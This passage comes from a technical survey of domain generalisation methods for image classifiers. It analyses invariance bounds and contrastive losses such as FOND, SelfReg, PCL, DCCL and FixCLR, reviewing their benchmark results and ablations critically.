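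Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019), in *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, prove a general version. Let $H$ denote entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, with $d$ for the domain, $y$ for the class and $h$ for the representation. Then

$$H(d\mid h)\;\le\;H(d,y\mid h)\;=\;H(y\mid h)+H(d\mid y,h)\;\le\;H(y\mid h)+H(d\mid y).$$

Marginal invariance means that $h$ carries no information about the domain, so $H(d\mid h)=H(d)$. It follows that

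$$H(y\mid h)\;\ge\;H(d)-H(d\mid y).$$

The right-hand side is the mutual information between domain and class, which measures how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the domain. It is 0.19 bits in the example, so an encoder whose output contains no information about the domain must leave at least 0.19 bits of uncertainty about the class.

The same inequality limits how much invariance is possible without losing accuracy. If $h$ determines the class, then $H(y\mid h)=0$ and $H(d\mid h)$ is at most $H(d\mid y)$. A domain-linked class adds nothing to $H(d\mid y)$, because knowing the class fixes the domain. Any representation that identifies source squares therefore also reveals that they came from the red domain, which is harmless in itself.

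Akuzawa and colleagues' method, AFLAC, therefore trains the encoder so that the discriminator's predictions match the actual frequency of each domain within the class. For a square, the target is red with probability 1, so removing the shape no longer lowers the encoder's loss. AFLAC leaves the colour of squares unconstrained, because a discriminator given the colour also predicts red and removing it doesn't lower the loss either.

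The measured benefits are modest. On PACS, AFLAC averaged 68.0%, compared with 67.2% for a version that ignored the class and 67.4% for plain training. On rotated digits with unequal class frequencies, the figures were 94.2%, 93.3% and 92.3%, in the same order. Every class occurred in every domain in both datasets, so neither experiment tests a domain-linked class.

Yang and colleagues' results also suggest that erasure can happen but does not always. DANN, the standard adversarial method, scored below plain training on four of their five benchmarks, with the largest drop on TerraIncognita (68.7% against 75.3%). On VLCS it scored higher overall (77.5% against 76.3%) and on the missing combinations. The test sets contained every combination of domain and class in equal numbers, so losing domain as a clue to class does not fully explain the drops.

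### What transfer from other classes requires

The sources do show that colour is irrelevant for circles and triangles. Whether this lesson extends to squares depends on the encoder. Suppose that its output is a sum of three parts:

$$h=u(\text{shape})+v(\text{colour})+w(\text{shape},\text{colour}).$$

If $w$ is zero, bringing red and blue circles together forces $v(\text{red})=v(\text{blue})$, which removes the difference between red and blue for squares too. If $w$ can take any value, the encoder can ignore colour for circles and triangles but keep it for squares. The loss is the same for both encoders. Transfer therefore works only if the network handles domain differences in much the same way for every class. The differences must also be similar across classes, and the features that identify the domain-linked class must still be present in the target domain. A dog's fur, for example,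 may not be visible in a sketch.

Kaai's theoretical argument explains why domain-linked classes are harder, but it does not show that transfer occurs. It starts from a known bound on target error that depends partly on how much the source and target representations differ. Since the target is unavailable, methods reduce the differences among the sources instead. A domain-linked class appears in only one source domain, so that domain can only be compared with itself. The difference is zero for every encoder and therefore gives no guidance on which encoder to choose.

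Experiments suggest that networks transfer invariances poorly from large classes to small ones. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained networks on handwritten characters from 49 classes, with 4,828 images in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They altered each image by rotating it or by changing its background brightness or stroke thickness. These alterations affect all classes alike, so what a network learns from large classes ought to help with small ones. Yet altering a test image changed the networks' predictions much more for small classes than for large ones. Showing the small classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

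The pattern persisted when every class had the same number of original characters and the classes differed only in how many altered versions the network saw. A domain-linked class is similar, since it may have many images but all from one domain. However, these networks used cross-entropy, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks trained with a contrastive loss would transfer better.

Zhou and colleagues address this by training a generative model of the alterations, without class labels, and applying it to images from the small classes. In the running example, such a model could turn red squares blue, creating the missing cross-domain positives. The method worked for brightness and stroke thickness, but they did not try it for rotation because they knew of no similar model that had learned to rotate images.

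In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found a further obstacle. They trained CLIP models, which use a contrastive loss to match images with captions, on controlled mixtures of image styles, then tested them on sketches of classes that had appeared in other styles but never as sketches.

| Sketches in the training data | Accuracy on the missing sketches |
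|---|---|
| None | 30.1% |
| Other classes that are possible answers in the test | 28.1% |
| Only classes that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| The tested classes as well | 44.3% |

Training on sketches of some classes made the models slightly worse at recognising sketches of the other classes. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the models learned the shortcut that a sketch always shows a class they have seen sketched. The corresponding shortcut in the running example is that blue items are never squares. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the sketches in the third row came from a different dataset, but it suggests that adding data from a domain can hurt recognition of the classes missing from that data.

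### How FOND tries to transfer invariance

FOND, the method that Kaai and colleagues designed for domain-linked classes, adds two terms to the classification loss:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_{\text{con}}\mathcal L_{\text{con}}+\lambda_{\text{eq}}\big|\mathcal L^{\text{linked}}_{\text{class}}-\mathcal L^{\text{shared}}_{\text{class}}\big|.$$

The contrastive term is a supervised contrastive loss on the output of a projection head, with weights on particular pairs. For anchor $i$, it is

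$$L_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\ln\frac{\alpha_{ip}\,e^{s_{ip}/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}\beta_{ia}\,e^{s_{ia}/\tau}}.$$

The weight $\alpha_{ip}$ equals a constant $a\ge1$ for cross-domain positives and 1 for other positives. The weight $\beta_{ia}$ equals a constant $b\ge1$ for same-domain negatives and 1 for everything else.

Raising $b$ makes same-domain negatives push harder. In the original running example, with a batch of 20 and an encoder that records only colour at the spacing that minimises its loss, the single red triangle has a softmax share of 0.09 for a red circle. Setting $b=4$ raises that share to 0.28. Raising $b$ also strengthens the push between squares and their same-domain negatives, but it still gives the encoder no reason to discard the squares' colour.

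The weight on positives has no such effect in the formula as printed. Because $\alpha_{ip}$ multiplies the numerator inside the logarithm, it becomes a separate term, $\ln\alpha_{ip}$, that does not depend on the representation. This term has zero gradient, so changing $a$ changes the value of the loss but not the training. The same formula appears in Kaai's thesis. The experiments may have applied the weight differently, for instance by multiplying the whole logarithm by it.

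The equalising term comes from research on fairness, which often requires a model to treat two groups alike. Kaai and colleagues penalise the gap between the average classification losses on domain-shared and domain-linked classes. They could not require the same predictions for both groups, because the groups consist of different classes. The penalty is meant to make what the network learns from domain-shared classes useful for domain-linked ones.

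In practice the term reweights the classes. If domain-linked examples make up a share $r$ of the batch and have the higher loss, the classification and equalising terms together come to

$$(r+\lambda_{\text{eq}})\,\mathcal L^{\text{linked}}_{\text{class}}+(1-r-\lambda_{\text{eq}})\,\mathcal L^{\text{shared}}_{\text{class}}.$$

With $r=0.1$ and $\lambda_{\text{eq}}=0.5$, the weight on domain-linked classes rises from 0.1 to 0.6 if they have the higher loss. If they have the lower loss, their weight becomes −0.4, so training makes the network worse at them until the losses are equal. This could well happen, because the domain helps identify these classes in the source data. The term also compares only source losses, which a network can equalise while still relying on colour to recognise squares.

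### What FOND achieved

Kaai and colleagues tested FOND on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome with an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet. They removed training data so that every domain-shared class occurred in two of the three source domains and every domain-linked class in one. In one setting about two thirds of the classes were domain-shared, and in the other about one third. The table gives accuracy on the domain-linked classes in the target domains. Each row after the second adds one component to the row above.

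| Method | VLCS, many shared | PACS, many shared | OfficeHome, many shared | Average, many shared | Average, few shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 51.8% | 13.7% | 37.5% | 34.3% | 41.9% |
| With contrastive loss, equal weights | 51.3% | 17.3% | 39.1% | 35.9% | 41.0% |
| With weight on cross-domain positives | 44.0% | 15.4% | 41.7% | 33.7% | 41.4% |
| With weight on same-domain negatives | 51.7% | 17.5% | 40.8% | 36.7% | 41.5% |
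| With equalising term (FOND) | 72.1% | 19.1% | 40.6% | 43.9% | 41.2% |

With many shared classes, FOND's average is 9.6 points above plain training. VLCS accounts for 6.8 of those points, and only one of its five classes was domain-linked in this setting. The gain on VLCS disappears without the equalising term. Since that term can greatly increase the weight on a single class, the network may simply have predicted that class more often. A classifier that assigned every image to that class would score 100% on this measure. Kaai and colleagues do report that the gain came at the expense of the domain-shared classes. They did not compare FOND with a method that only gives domain-linked classes more weight, which would be the obvious control.

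The other two datasets give weaker but more balanced support. On PACS, FOND scored 19.1%, slightly above the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes, while plain training did no better than guessing. Kaai's thesis puts plain training slightly higher, at 14.7%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. On OfficeHome, which had the most domain-linked classes, FOND gained 3.1 points. An unweighted contrastive loss provided about half of that gain and two thirds of the gain on PACS. But a contrastive loss does not always help. SelfReg, another contrastive method, averaged 31.6% with many shared classes, below plain training.

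In the third row, adding the weight on cross-domain positives raised accuracy by 2.6 points on OfficeHome and lowered it by 7.3 points on VLCS. This is puzzling, because the weight should make no difference if the code follows the printed formula. The code may differ from the formula, or the changes may come from the separate hyperparameter searches run with and without the weight.

With few shared classes, FOND scored 0.7 points below plain training. Kaai and colleagues conclude that the method needs enough domain-shared classes to learn from. The averages for the two settings alone cannot show this, because they cover different sets of domain-linked classes. They therefore followed the classes that were domain-linked in both settings. When more of the other classes were shared, FOND did better on these classes in VLCS and PACS, but every method did worse on them in OfficeHome. Kaai and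 colleagues leave a more direct test of transfer to future work: training a classifier for domain-linked classes alone, with and without examples of shared classes.

All these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose hyperparameters on the same target domains they used to report results. For each method, they tried five random hyperparameter choices and kept the one with the best accuracy on domain-linked classes in the held-out domains. They used source validation only to decide which version of the network to keep within each training run. Kaai counts 360 runs per method, which is the product of three datasets, two settings, four target domains, five hyperparameter choices and three repeats, leaving none for a separate selection stage.

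Picking the best of five results raises the reported accuracy considerably when results are noisy. If accuracy varied by chance with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five would be about 6 points above the average. Every method had the same number of tries, but picking the best favours methods whose target accuracy varies most between settings. FOND has more settings to vary than plain training, including the weights on its two added terms. Accuracy on a single class, as in VLCS, is also likely to be especially noisy.

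## Why plain contrastive training can lower accuracy, and the repairs

Adding a contrastive loss can make a classifier less accurate on unseen domains. Wei and colleagues tested self-contrast, in which an anchor's only positive is another altered copy of the same image. Adding it to a 50-layer ResNet lowered average accuracy on OfficeHome from 70.6% to 68.9%. Nearly all of the drop came from clip art, where accuracy fell from 57.7% to 51.4%, while the other three domains each changed by less than a point.

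The 70.6% comes from a baseline that uses weight averaging, where the final classifier has the mean of the network's parameters over many training steps instead of those from the last step. Plain training without averaging scored 67.6%.

Self-contrast ignores class labels, so it treats other images of the anchor's class as negatives. A batch of 96 OfficeHome images contains only one or two of these on average, but they can supply most of the force pushing the anchor away from its negatives. Suppose one same-class image has a similarity of 0.8 to the anchor and the other 94 images have a similarity of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the same-class image has $e^{6}\approx 403$ times the weight of each other image and supplies 81% of that force. This works against the classification loss, which trains the model to give both images the same label.

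Wei and colleagues' results with other self-supervised methods fit this explanation. MoCo, which also pushes all other images away, scored 69.7%. BYOL, which has no negatives, scored 70.7%, and SwAV, which compares images through the clusters they fall into, scored 71.5%. The methods differ in other ways too, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The supervised contrastive loss avoids the problem because it treats images of the anchor's class as positives. But Yao, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *PCL*, found it ineffective for domain generalisation. They argue that positives from different domains differ so much that forcing them together harms generalisation. Wei and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that training links the domains within a class too weakly.

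### Connectivity within a class

Their account relies on augmentation, the random cropping, recolouring and similar changes that produce altered copies of an image. Two images $x_i$ and $x_j$ are connected if some augmentation of one gives the same result as some augmentation of the other, so that $a_i(x_i)=a_j(x_j)$. If the encoder gives every altered copy of an image the same representation as the original, then

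$$f(x_i)=f(a_i(x_i))=f(a_j(x_j))=f(x_j).$$

If chains of such links join all the images of a class, those images all share one representation, which is another way class collapse can occur. Wei and colleagues take this result from earlier theory and acknowledge that real data won't satisfy its assumptions exactly.

The links have to connect images from different domains but the same class. In the running example, recolouring a red circle blue links it to the blue circles. Blurring it until the shape disappears would link it to the triangles as well, and the two classes would merge.

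When domains differ a lot, it is hard to link images of the same class across them. *Promoting Semantic Connectivity* (2023), which deals with self-supervised training, points out that hand-designed augmentation can hardly turn a sketch of a cat into a photo. Both augmented copies of a sketch still look like sketches, so the encoder can match them by style. Stronger augmentation weakens the links between images of the same domain, according to a proposition in the paper's supplement, but that does not guarantee links to other domains. Cross-domain positives create those links directly by using class labels to pair images from different domains.

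### A new domain on the wrong side

Wei and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a plane. The two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common. In the source domain, the first coordinate $x_1$ is $y$ times a number drawn uniformly between 1.25 and 1.75. For the new domain, drawing that number between 0.25 and 0.75 instead reproduces their result. The second coordinate is irrelevant. The task is easy because the sign of $x_1$ gives the class in both domains.

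Now let the encoder place each item on a circle at the angle

$$\theta(x)=\pi\,\big(x_1-\operatorname{sgn}(x_1)\big).$$

The formula here uses the sign of $x_1$ where the published one uses the label $y$, because an encoder cannot use the label of a test item. The sign and the label agree in both domains.

| Items | $x_1$ | Angle | Half of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, class 1 | 1.25 to 1.75 | 45° to 135° | upper |
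| Source, class −1 | −1.75 to −1.25 | −135° to −45° | lower |
| New domain, class 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −135° to −45° | lower |
| New domain, class −1 | −0.75 to −0.25 | 45° to 135° | upper |

A classifier that assigns the upper half of the circle to class 1 is right on every source item and wrong on every item from the new domain. Self-contrast with weak augmentation doesn't prevent this, because it only keeps altered copies of an item together and spreads different items out, and the encoder already does both on the source data. Spreading the source items over the whole circle would lower the loss further, but the loss still wouldn't depend on where the encoder puts the new domain.

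Stronger augmentation can fix this. Suppose it multiplies $x_1$ by a random factor between 0.2 and 1, which never changes the sign of $x_1$. Any two source items of the same class then have an altered copy in common, so an encoder that uses only $x_1$ must map each class to a single point. The loss is lowest when the two points are opposite each other, for instance at $\theta=\tfrac{\pi}{2}\operatorname{sgn}(x_1)$. The altered copies also cover the range of the new domain, so accuracy there is 100%.

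Besides linking the source items in each class, the augmentation has to produce copies that reach the unseen domain, which nobody can check during training. For example, a factor between 0.7 and 1 would still connect every pair of source items in a class, but the altered copies would get no closer to zero than 0.875. The encoder's output between 0.25 and 0.75 would again be unconstrained, so accuracy on the new domain could be anything from 0% to 100%.

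### Do very different positives cause harm?

Wei and colleagues' results on OfficeHome are evidence against Yao and colleagues' explanation. With positives only from the anchor's own domain, accuracy was 70.4%, about the same as with no contrastive loss. Allowing positives from any domain raised it to 71.8%, and using only cross-domain positives gave 71.9%. If forcing distant examples together were the main problem, using only cross-domain positives should have given the lowest accuracy. Guo and Lovell's triplet loss also did better on PACS when all its positives came from other domains.

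The supervised contrastive loss already includes cross-domain positives, although Wei and colleagues present them as a departure from it. Their version is therefore close to the loss that Yao and colleagues found ineffective, but with stronger augmentation. The two results may differ because of the augmentation, the weight averaging or the tuning. OfficeHome may also be a mild case, since three of its four domains are photographs or fairly realistic pictures.

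### SelfReg: positives only

One repair is to drop the negatives. Kim, Park and colleagues (2021), in *SelfReg*, argue that negatives make training unstable unless the batch happens to contain useful ones. For each example $i$, they choose a random example $j$ of the same class from the batch and minimise

$$L_{\text{ind}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert h_i-q(h_j)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $q$ is a small extra network. A second loss replaces $q(h_j)$ with a random blend of $q(h_i)$ and $q(h_j)$, which can mix two domains but never two classes. The method applies these losses both to the representation and to the logits, the class scores that the classifier computes from it. It also multiplies them by the classification loss whenever that is below 1, because otherwise they come to dominate training.

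A loss with only positives is zero if the encoder sends every input to the same point. This is representation collapse, and it is worse than class collapse because the classes merge too. Kim and colleagues added $q$ to prevent it, following self-supervised methods such as BYOL, but the loss is still zero if $q$ maps the common point to itself. The classification loss makes collapse a poor solution, because the cross-entropy on seven equally common classes cannot fall below $\ln 7\approx1.95$ if every input has the same representation.

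An ablation by Kim and colleagues, using PACS and an 18-layer ResNet, supports this reading. Each row below adds one component to the previous row.

| Components | Accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 81.12% | |
| Pairwise loss on the logits | 82.62% | +1.50 |
| Pairwise loss on the representation | 82.75% | +0.13 |
| Blending across domains | 82.84% | +0.09 |
| Extra network $q$ | 83.05% | +0.21 |
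| Weight averaging | 83.30% | +0.25 |
| Ordering the source domains during training | 83.62% | +0.32 |

Without $q$, accuracy was only 0.21 points lower, less than half the standard deviation between runs, so the network had not collapsed. Most of the total gain came from the loss on the logits. This loss pulls the scores of same-class examples together, which resembles Puli and colleagues' proposal to aim for equal margins and may be why it works better than the loss on the representation. But the loss on the representation was added second in the ablation, and it might have improved accuracy more by itself.

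The classification loss is not always enough to replace negatives, as the fall in Correct-N-Contrast's average accuracy without them showed.

SelfReg also does little against a strong domain-class correlation, because it ignores the domain when it chooses pairs. In the running example, two random circles differ in colour 18% of the time and in extracted shape 32% of the time. If the score is $a\,c+b\,s$, with colour $c$ and extracted shape $s$ coded as ±1, the average squared difference between two same-class items is

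$$0.72\,a^2+1.28\,b^2.$$

The loss therefore penalises shape more than colour. With only cross-domain pairs, the first coefficient would be 4 and the loss would mainly penalise colour.

SelfReg can help without cross-domain pairs. When Kim and colleagues trained on one PACS domain and tested on the other three, SelfReg averaged 59.6%, compared with 58.7% for RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most. But the gain over plain training may depend on the set-up. In DomainBed, without weight averaging or the ordering of domains, SelfReg scored 85.6% on PACS and plain training scored 85.5%.

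### PCL: comparing examples with class proxies

Yao and colleagues' method keeps the idea of attraction but changes its target. It replaces comparisons between pairs of examples with comparisons between examples and proxies. A proxy is a learned vector that stands for a whole class. *PCL* has its own version of the loss, but *Center Contrastive Loss for Metric Learning* (2023) gives a general form that shows the principle. For an example $z$ of class $y$, with proxies $c_1,\dots,c_K$,

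$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{S(z,c_y)}}{e^{S(z,c_y)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{S(z,c_j)}},$$

where $S$ is the similarity divided by the temperature. This has the same form as the cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier whose weight vectors are the proxies.

A proxy-based loss allows some distance between domains. Suppose a photographed dog and a sketched dog lie on opposite sides of the dog proxy, each with a similarity of 0.9 to it and 0 to the other six proxies. Their similarity to each other is only 0.62. At a temperature of 0.1, the softmax assigns the dog proxy a probability of 99.9% for each image, so the loss hardly moves either of them.

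The supervised contrastive loss would keep pulling the dog photo and the dog sketch together. Suppose the photo is the anchor and its only positives are the sketch and a second photo, which has a similarity of 0.95 to the anchor. If we ignore the negatives, the second photo takes 96% of the softmax and the sketch takes 4%, although each has a target of 50%. The loss therefore pulls the anchor towards the sketch and away from the second photo.

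This tolerance depends on the example's own proxy being in the denominator. An older loss, ProxyNCA, leaves it out. *Center Contrastive Loss for Metric Learning* shows that the gradient for the correct proxy then has a constant scale, so the loss keeps pulling examples that are already close enough.

Proxies also help when a batch has few cross-domain positives, because every example has a proxy. *Causality-based Dual-Contrastive Learning Framework for Domain Generalization* (2023) adds example-to-prototype and prototype-to-prototype losses to the usual example-to-example loss. However, a proxy loss in the general form above would not remove colour in the running example, because colour is still the better predictor of the source labels.

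In Wei and colleagues' tables, PCL beat the weight-averaged baseline by 0.6 to 2.1 points on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, but fell 1.1 points short of it on both VLCS and DomainNet. The gains do not show that distant positives caused the lower accuracy of plain contrastive training, because proxies change several things at once.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation of disentanglement*, also think that very difficult cross-domain pairs can hamper generalisation, and they go further by not trying to match the domains at all. Their contrastive loss pulls examples towards a prototype of their own domain and away from those of other domains. Each source domain has its own classifier, and at test time the method weights these classifiers by how close the new image is to each domain's prototype. The label for a sketch-like painting might therefore depend mostly on the classifier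 trained on sketches. The method would be a poor choice in the running example, where both classifiers could learn to ignore shape because always answering "circle" is right for 90% of red items.

### DCCL: links across domains and to the pretrained network

Wei and colleagues' own method, domain-connecting contrastive learning (DCCL), has three parts. The first combines cross-domain positives with stronger augmentation, in practice larger random colour changes.

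The second part, anchoring, uses the pretrained network as it was before training on the source domains. Half the time, the positive for an image $x$ is an altered image of the same class. The other half, it is the frozen pretrained network's representation of $x$ itself, passed through the projection head:

$$z^{+}=\begin{cases}\pi(f(x^{+})) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12,\\[2pt] \pi(f_{\text{pre}}(x)) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

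The contrastive loss $L_{\text{con}}$ then has the usual softmax form, with negatives drawn from all the training data.

The third part trains a small generative model to reconstruct the pretrained features from the current ones. Its loss $L_{\text{gen}}$ is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that keeps the model's internal code close to a fixed distribution. The full objective is $L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{con}}+\beta L_{\text{gen}}$, and none of its parts needs domain labels.

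The pretrained network is used because it has already learned from a wide range of images, so it may connect the unseen domain to the sources. To test this, Wei and colleagues measured connectivity without augmentation. They joined two images of the same class whenever their representations were closer than a threshold, and found the smallest threshold $t$ that connected the whole class. The measure is $(t-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between images in the class. Lower values mean better connectivity.

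| | PACS | VLCS | TerraIncognita | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| After plain training | 1.37 | 1.78 | 3.31 | 2.85 |
| DCCL's gain over weight averaging | 1.0 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

Plain training made connectivity worse on all four benchmarks, and DCCL gained most on the two where connectivity had worsened most. But a single isolated image can determine $t$, so a tight class with one outlier can score worse than a loosely spread one. The measure also ignores other classes, so a network that mixed dogs with horses could score well. Wei and colleagues don't report connectivity for DCCL, so the evidence linking its gains to better connectivity is indirect.

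The ablation on OfficeHome covers every combination of the three parts.

| Parts added to the weight-averaged baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 70.6% |
| Cross-domain positives and stronger augmentation | 71.8% |
| Anchoring | 72.3% |
| Reconstruction | 72.0% |
| Cross-domain positives, stronger augmentation and anchoring | 72.9% |
| Cross-domain positives, stronger augmentation and reconstruction | 72.6% |
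| Anchoring and reconstruction | 73.1% |
| All three | 73.5% |

The parts overlap, so their separate gains add up to more than the total gain of 2.9 points. A fair way to divide the total is to average each part's contribution over every possible order of adding the parts. That gives 1.2 points to anchoring, 0.9 to reconstruction, and 0.7 to the cross-domain positives with stronger augmentation. About three quarters of the gain comes from anchoring and reconstruction, the two parts that use the pretrained network.

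Cross-domain positives may add even less than this suggests. With anchoring, reconstruction and standard augmentation, accuracy was 73.0% with them and 73.1% without them. Their contribution to the full method appears only in combination with stronger augmentation. They may matter more on VLCS, where removing both them and the stronger augmentation reduced accuracy from 80.0% to 79.4%, a loss of 0.6 points from a total gain of 0.9.

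The effect of stronger augmentation fits the connectivity account better. On OfficeHome, it raised DCCL's accuracy from 73.0% to 73.5% but lowered the accuracy of plain cross-entropy training from 67.6% to 66.8%. Cross-entropy treats an altered copy as just another labelled example, whereas the contrastive loss uses it to link images.

One experiment suggests that anchoring may help simply by keeping the encoder close to its starting point, so that training on three domains doesn't overwrite its pretrained features. Wei and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on OfficeHome. Accuracy was 67.5% when they anchored it to its own pretrained features, 62.6% when they anchored it to those of a 50-layer ResNet, and 62.1% with weight averaging alone. If the benefit came from good connectivity in the anchor, the larger network should have worked well too.

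DCCL's advantage is much larger when labels are scarce. With 5% of the OfficeHome labels, it scored 57.5%, compared with 46.4% for weight averaging alone. MIRO, the second-best method in that comparison, also works by preserving pretrained features.

Preserving these features seems to work against the aim of making domains look alike. Li and colleagues found that a pretrained network's features separate the PACS domains, so if such features can be reconstructed from an encoder's output, that output must retain a good deal of information about the domain. Yet reconstruction alone raised accuracy on OfficeHome by 1.4 points.

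### FixCLR: repulsion only

If most training images have no label, positives become unreliable. *FixCLR* addresses this case, with ten labelled images per class on most benchmarks and the rest unlabelled. It builds on FixMatch, which classifies a lightly altered copy of an unlabelled image and, if the prediction is confident enough, uses that prediction as the label (a pseudo-label) for a heavily altered copy.

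Wrong pseudo-labels do more damage to positive pairs than to negative pairs. Suppose there are seven equally common classes, and pseudo-labels are right 80% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the other classes. Two images with the same pseudo-label then belong to different classes 35% of the time, so attraction would pull together many images that should stay apart. Two images with different pseudo-labels belong to the same class only 6% of the time, so repulsion would seldom separate images that belong together.

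FixCLR therefore uses repulsion alone. For $d$ source domains and $c$ classes, its loss is

$$L_C=\sum_{i=1}^{d}-\ln\frac{e^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}\exp\!\big(\operatorname{sim}(D^{i}_{-j},\,C_j)/\tau\big)},$$

where $C_j$ contains the representations of all images in class $j$ from any domain, $D^{i}_{-j}$ contains those from domain $i$ that are not in class $j$, and sim is the cosine similarity. The numerator is a constant, so it has no effect on the gradient. The loss falls as each domain's images move away from the classes they don't belong to.

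Nothing in the formula directly pulls a photographed dog towards a sketched one. That attraction comes from cross-entropy, which SelfReg relies on instead to keep the classes apart. Repulsion can still discourage representations from recording the domain. Cosine similarity depends only on a representation's direction, so the more of that direction records the domain, the less remains for separating the classes.

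The benefits vary widely. These results are for an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet.

| | FixMatch | With FixCLR |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.3% | 67.8% |
| PACS | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| OfficeHome | 56.3% | 57.8% |
| TerraIncognita | 28.3% | 33.8% |
| ImageNet-R (15 styles of picture) | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| FMOW (satellite images) | 24.5% | 24.5% |

FixCLR helped on three benchmarks and made no difference on the other three. Without pretraining, it lowered accuracy on PACS from 37.0% to 35.3% but raised it by 0.3 to 3.0 points on the other five.

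Adding attraction back to FixCLR lowered its accuracy. With SoftMatch, a variant of FixMatch that uses more pseudo-labels, FixCLR scored 35.5% on TerraIncognita without attraction and 24.0% with it. On ImageNet-R, the figures were 25.9% and 23.8%. The *FixCLR* paper treats this as support for Yao and colleagues' view that very different positives are harmful. But wrong pseudo-labels could produce the same result, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Repeating it with the true labels could do so.

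FixCLR also made the pseudo-labels on PACS more accurate, though fewer of them passed the confidence threshold. Plots of the PACS representations showed domain clusters with FixMatch and almost none with FixCLR. The plotted networks had trained on all four domains, so the plots don't show how the networks would represent an unseen domain. In the ordinary test, with one domain hidden during training, the two methods had the same accuracy on PACS.

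## When a representation matched across domains still fails

Methods that match domains assume that if the encoder represents the source domains alike, a classifier trained on them should also work on the target. But matching may remove information about the class, which lowers accuracy even on the sources. The representation may also match across the sources but not on the target, which nobody can check during training.

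### Matching whole domains

Marginal invariance forces a classifier to make each prediction equally often in every domain, as we saw in the example with squares. Suppose that in the original example, without squares, the classifier labels a share $q$ of the red items as circles, and therefore the same share of the blue ones. Nine in ten red items are circles, so it gets at least $0.9-q$ of the red items wrong. Only one in ten blue items is a circle, so it gets at least $q-0.1$ of the blue items wrong. The two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so the average error is at least 40%.

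Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove the general version for two classes in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. Their paper is about fairness, so the domains are groups of people. If a classifier predicts the positive class equally often in both groups, its error rates on the two groups add up to at least the difference in how common the positive class is in each group.

Requiring marginal invariance rules out shape, the feature we would want a classifier to use. A classifier that follows the extracted shape is wrong on only 20% of items, but it labels 74% of red items and 26% of blue items as circles, so the distribution of shape depends on colour.

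An earlier bound also covers representations that match only approximately. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, measure the difference between two distributions by the Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$, which lies between 0 and 1. For error rates $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ in two domains, they prove that

$$\varepsilon_i+\varepsilon_j\;\ge\;\frac12\Big(d_{JS}\big(P^i(Y),P^j(Y)\big)-d_{JS}\big(P^i(h),P^j(h)\big)\Big)^2$$

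whenever the labels differ at least as much as the representations do. They had one source and one target in mind, but the proof works for any two domains. In the running example the labels are 0.73 apart. With perfect matching the bound on the sum is 0.27, or 13% on average, which is true but much weaker than 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest.

Marginal matching can also fail when both domains have the same class frequencies. In another of their examples, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and belong to class 1 above −0.5, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and belong to class 1 below 1.5. A classifier that assigns class 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct in both domains. If an encoder adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, but with opposite labels.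 Any classifier that uses this representation is then wrong in exactly one domain at each point, so its two error rates add up to 1, and reducing the source error increases the target error.

Zhao and colleagues also trained the adversarial method DANN on pairs of digit datasets with different class frequencies. Target accuracy rose for fewer than ten iterations, then declined slowly while source accuracy kept improving. This fits the theory, but the datasets also differ in how the digits look, so the experiment doesn't show that the difference in class frequencies caused the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) draws the stronger conclusion that learning invariant representations while minimising source error is fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ.

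A supervised contrastive loss avoids the bound because it pulls together only items of the same class. If each class collapses to a point, the representations differ between domains exactly as much as the labels do, so the two distances cancel and the bound is zero. Similarly, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) notes that a fairness rule requiring equal error rates in two groups still permits a perfect classifier, even when the groups differ in class frequency. Contrastive training without class labels lacks this protection. Lewis and colleagues' pre-training, for instance, removes domain information without using class labels, so it could also remove class information if class frequencies differed between domains.

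### Matching within classes

Class-conditional invariance on the sources does not guarantee accuracy on the target either. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) shows this with an example with two input numbers. The stable feature $x_c$ determines the class, which is 1 if $x_c\ge0$ and 0 otherwise. Each domain has its own offset $\alpha$, and the encoder receives $x_1=x_c+\alpha$ and $x_2=\alpha$. Within each class, $x_c$ is spread evenly over a range that depends on the domain.

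| | Source 1 ($\alpha=1$) | Source 2 ($\alpha=2$) | Target ($\alpha=0$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_c$, class 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_c$, class 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to −1 | −2 to 0 |
| $x_1$, class 1 | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| $x_1$, class 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −2 to 0 |

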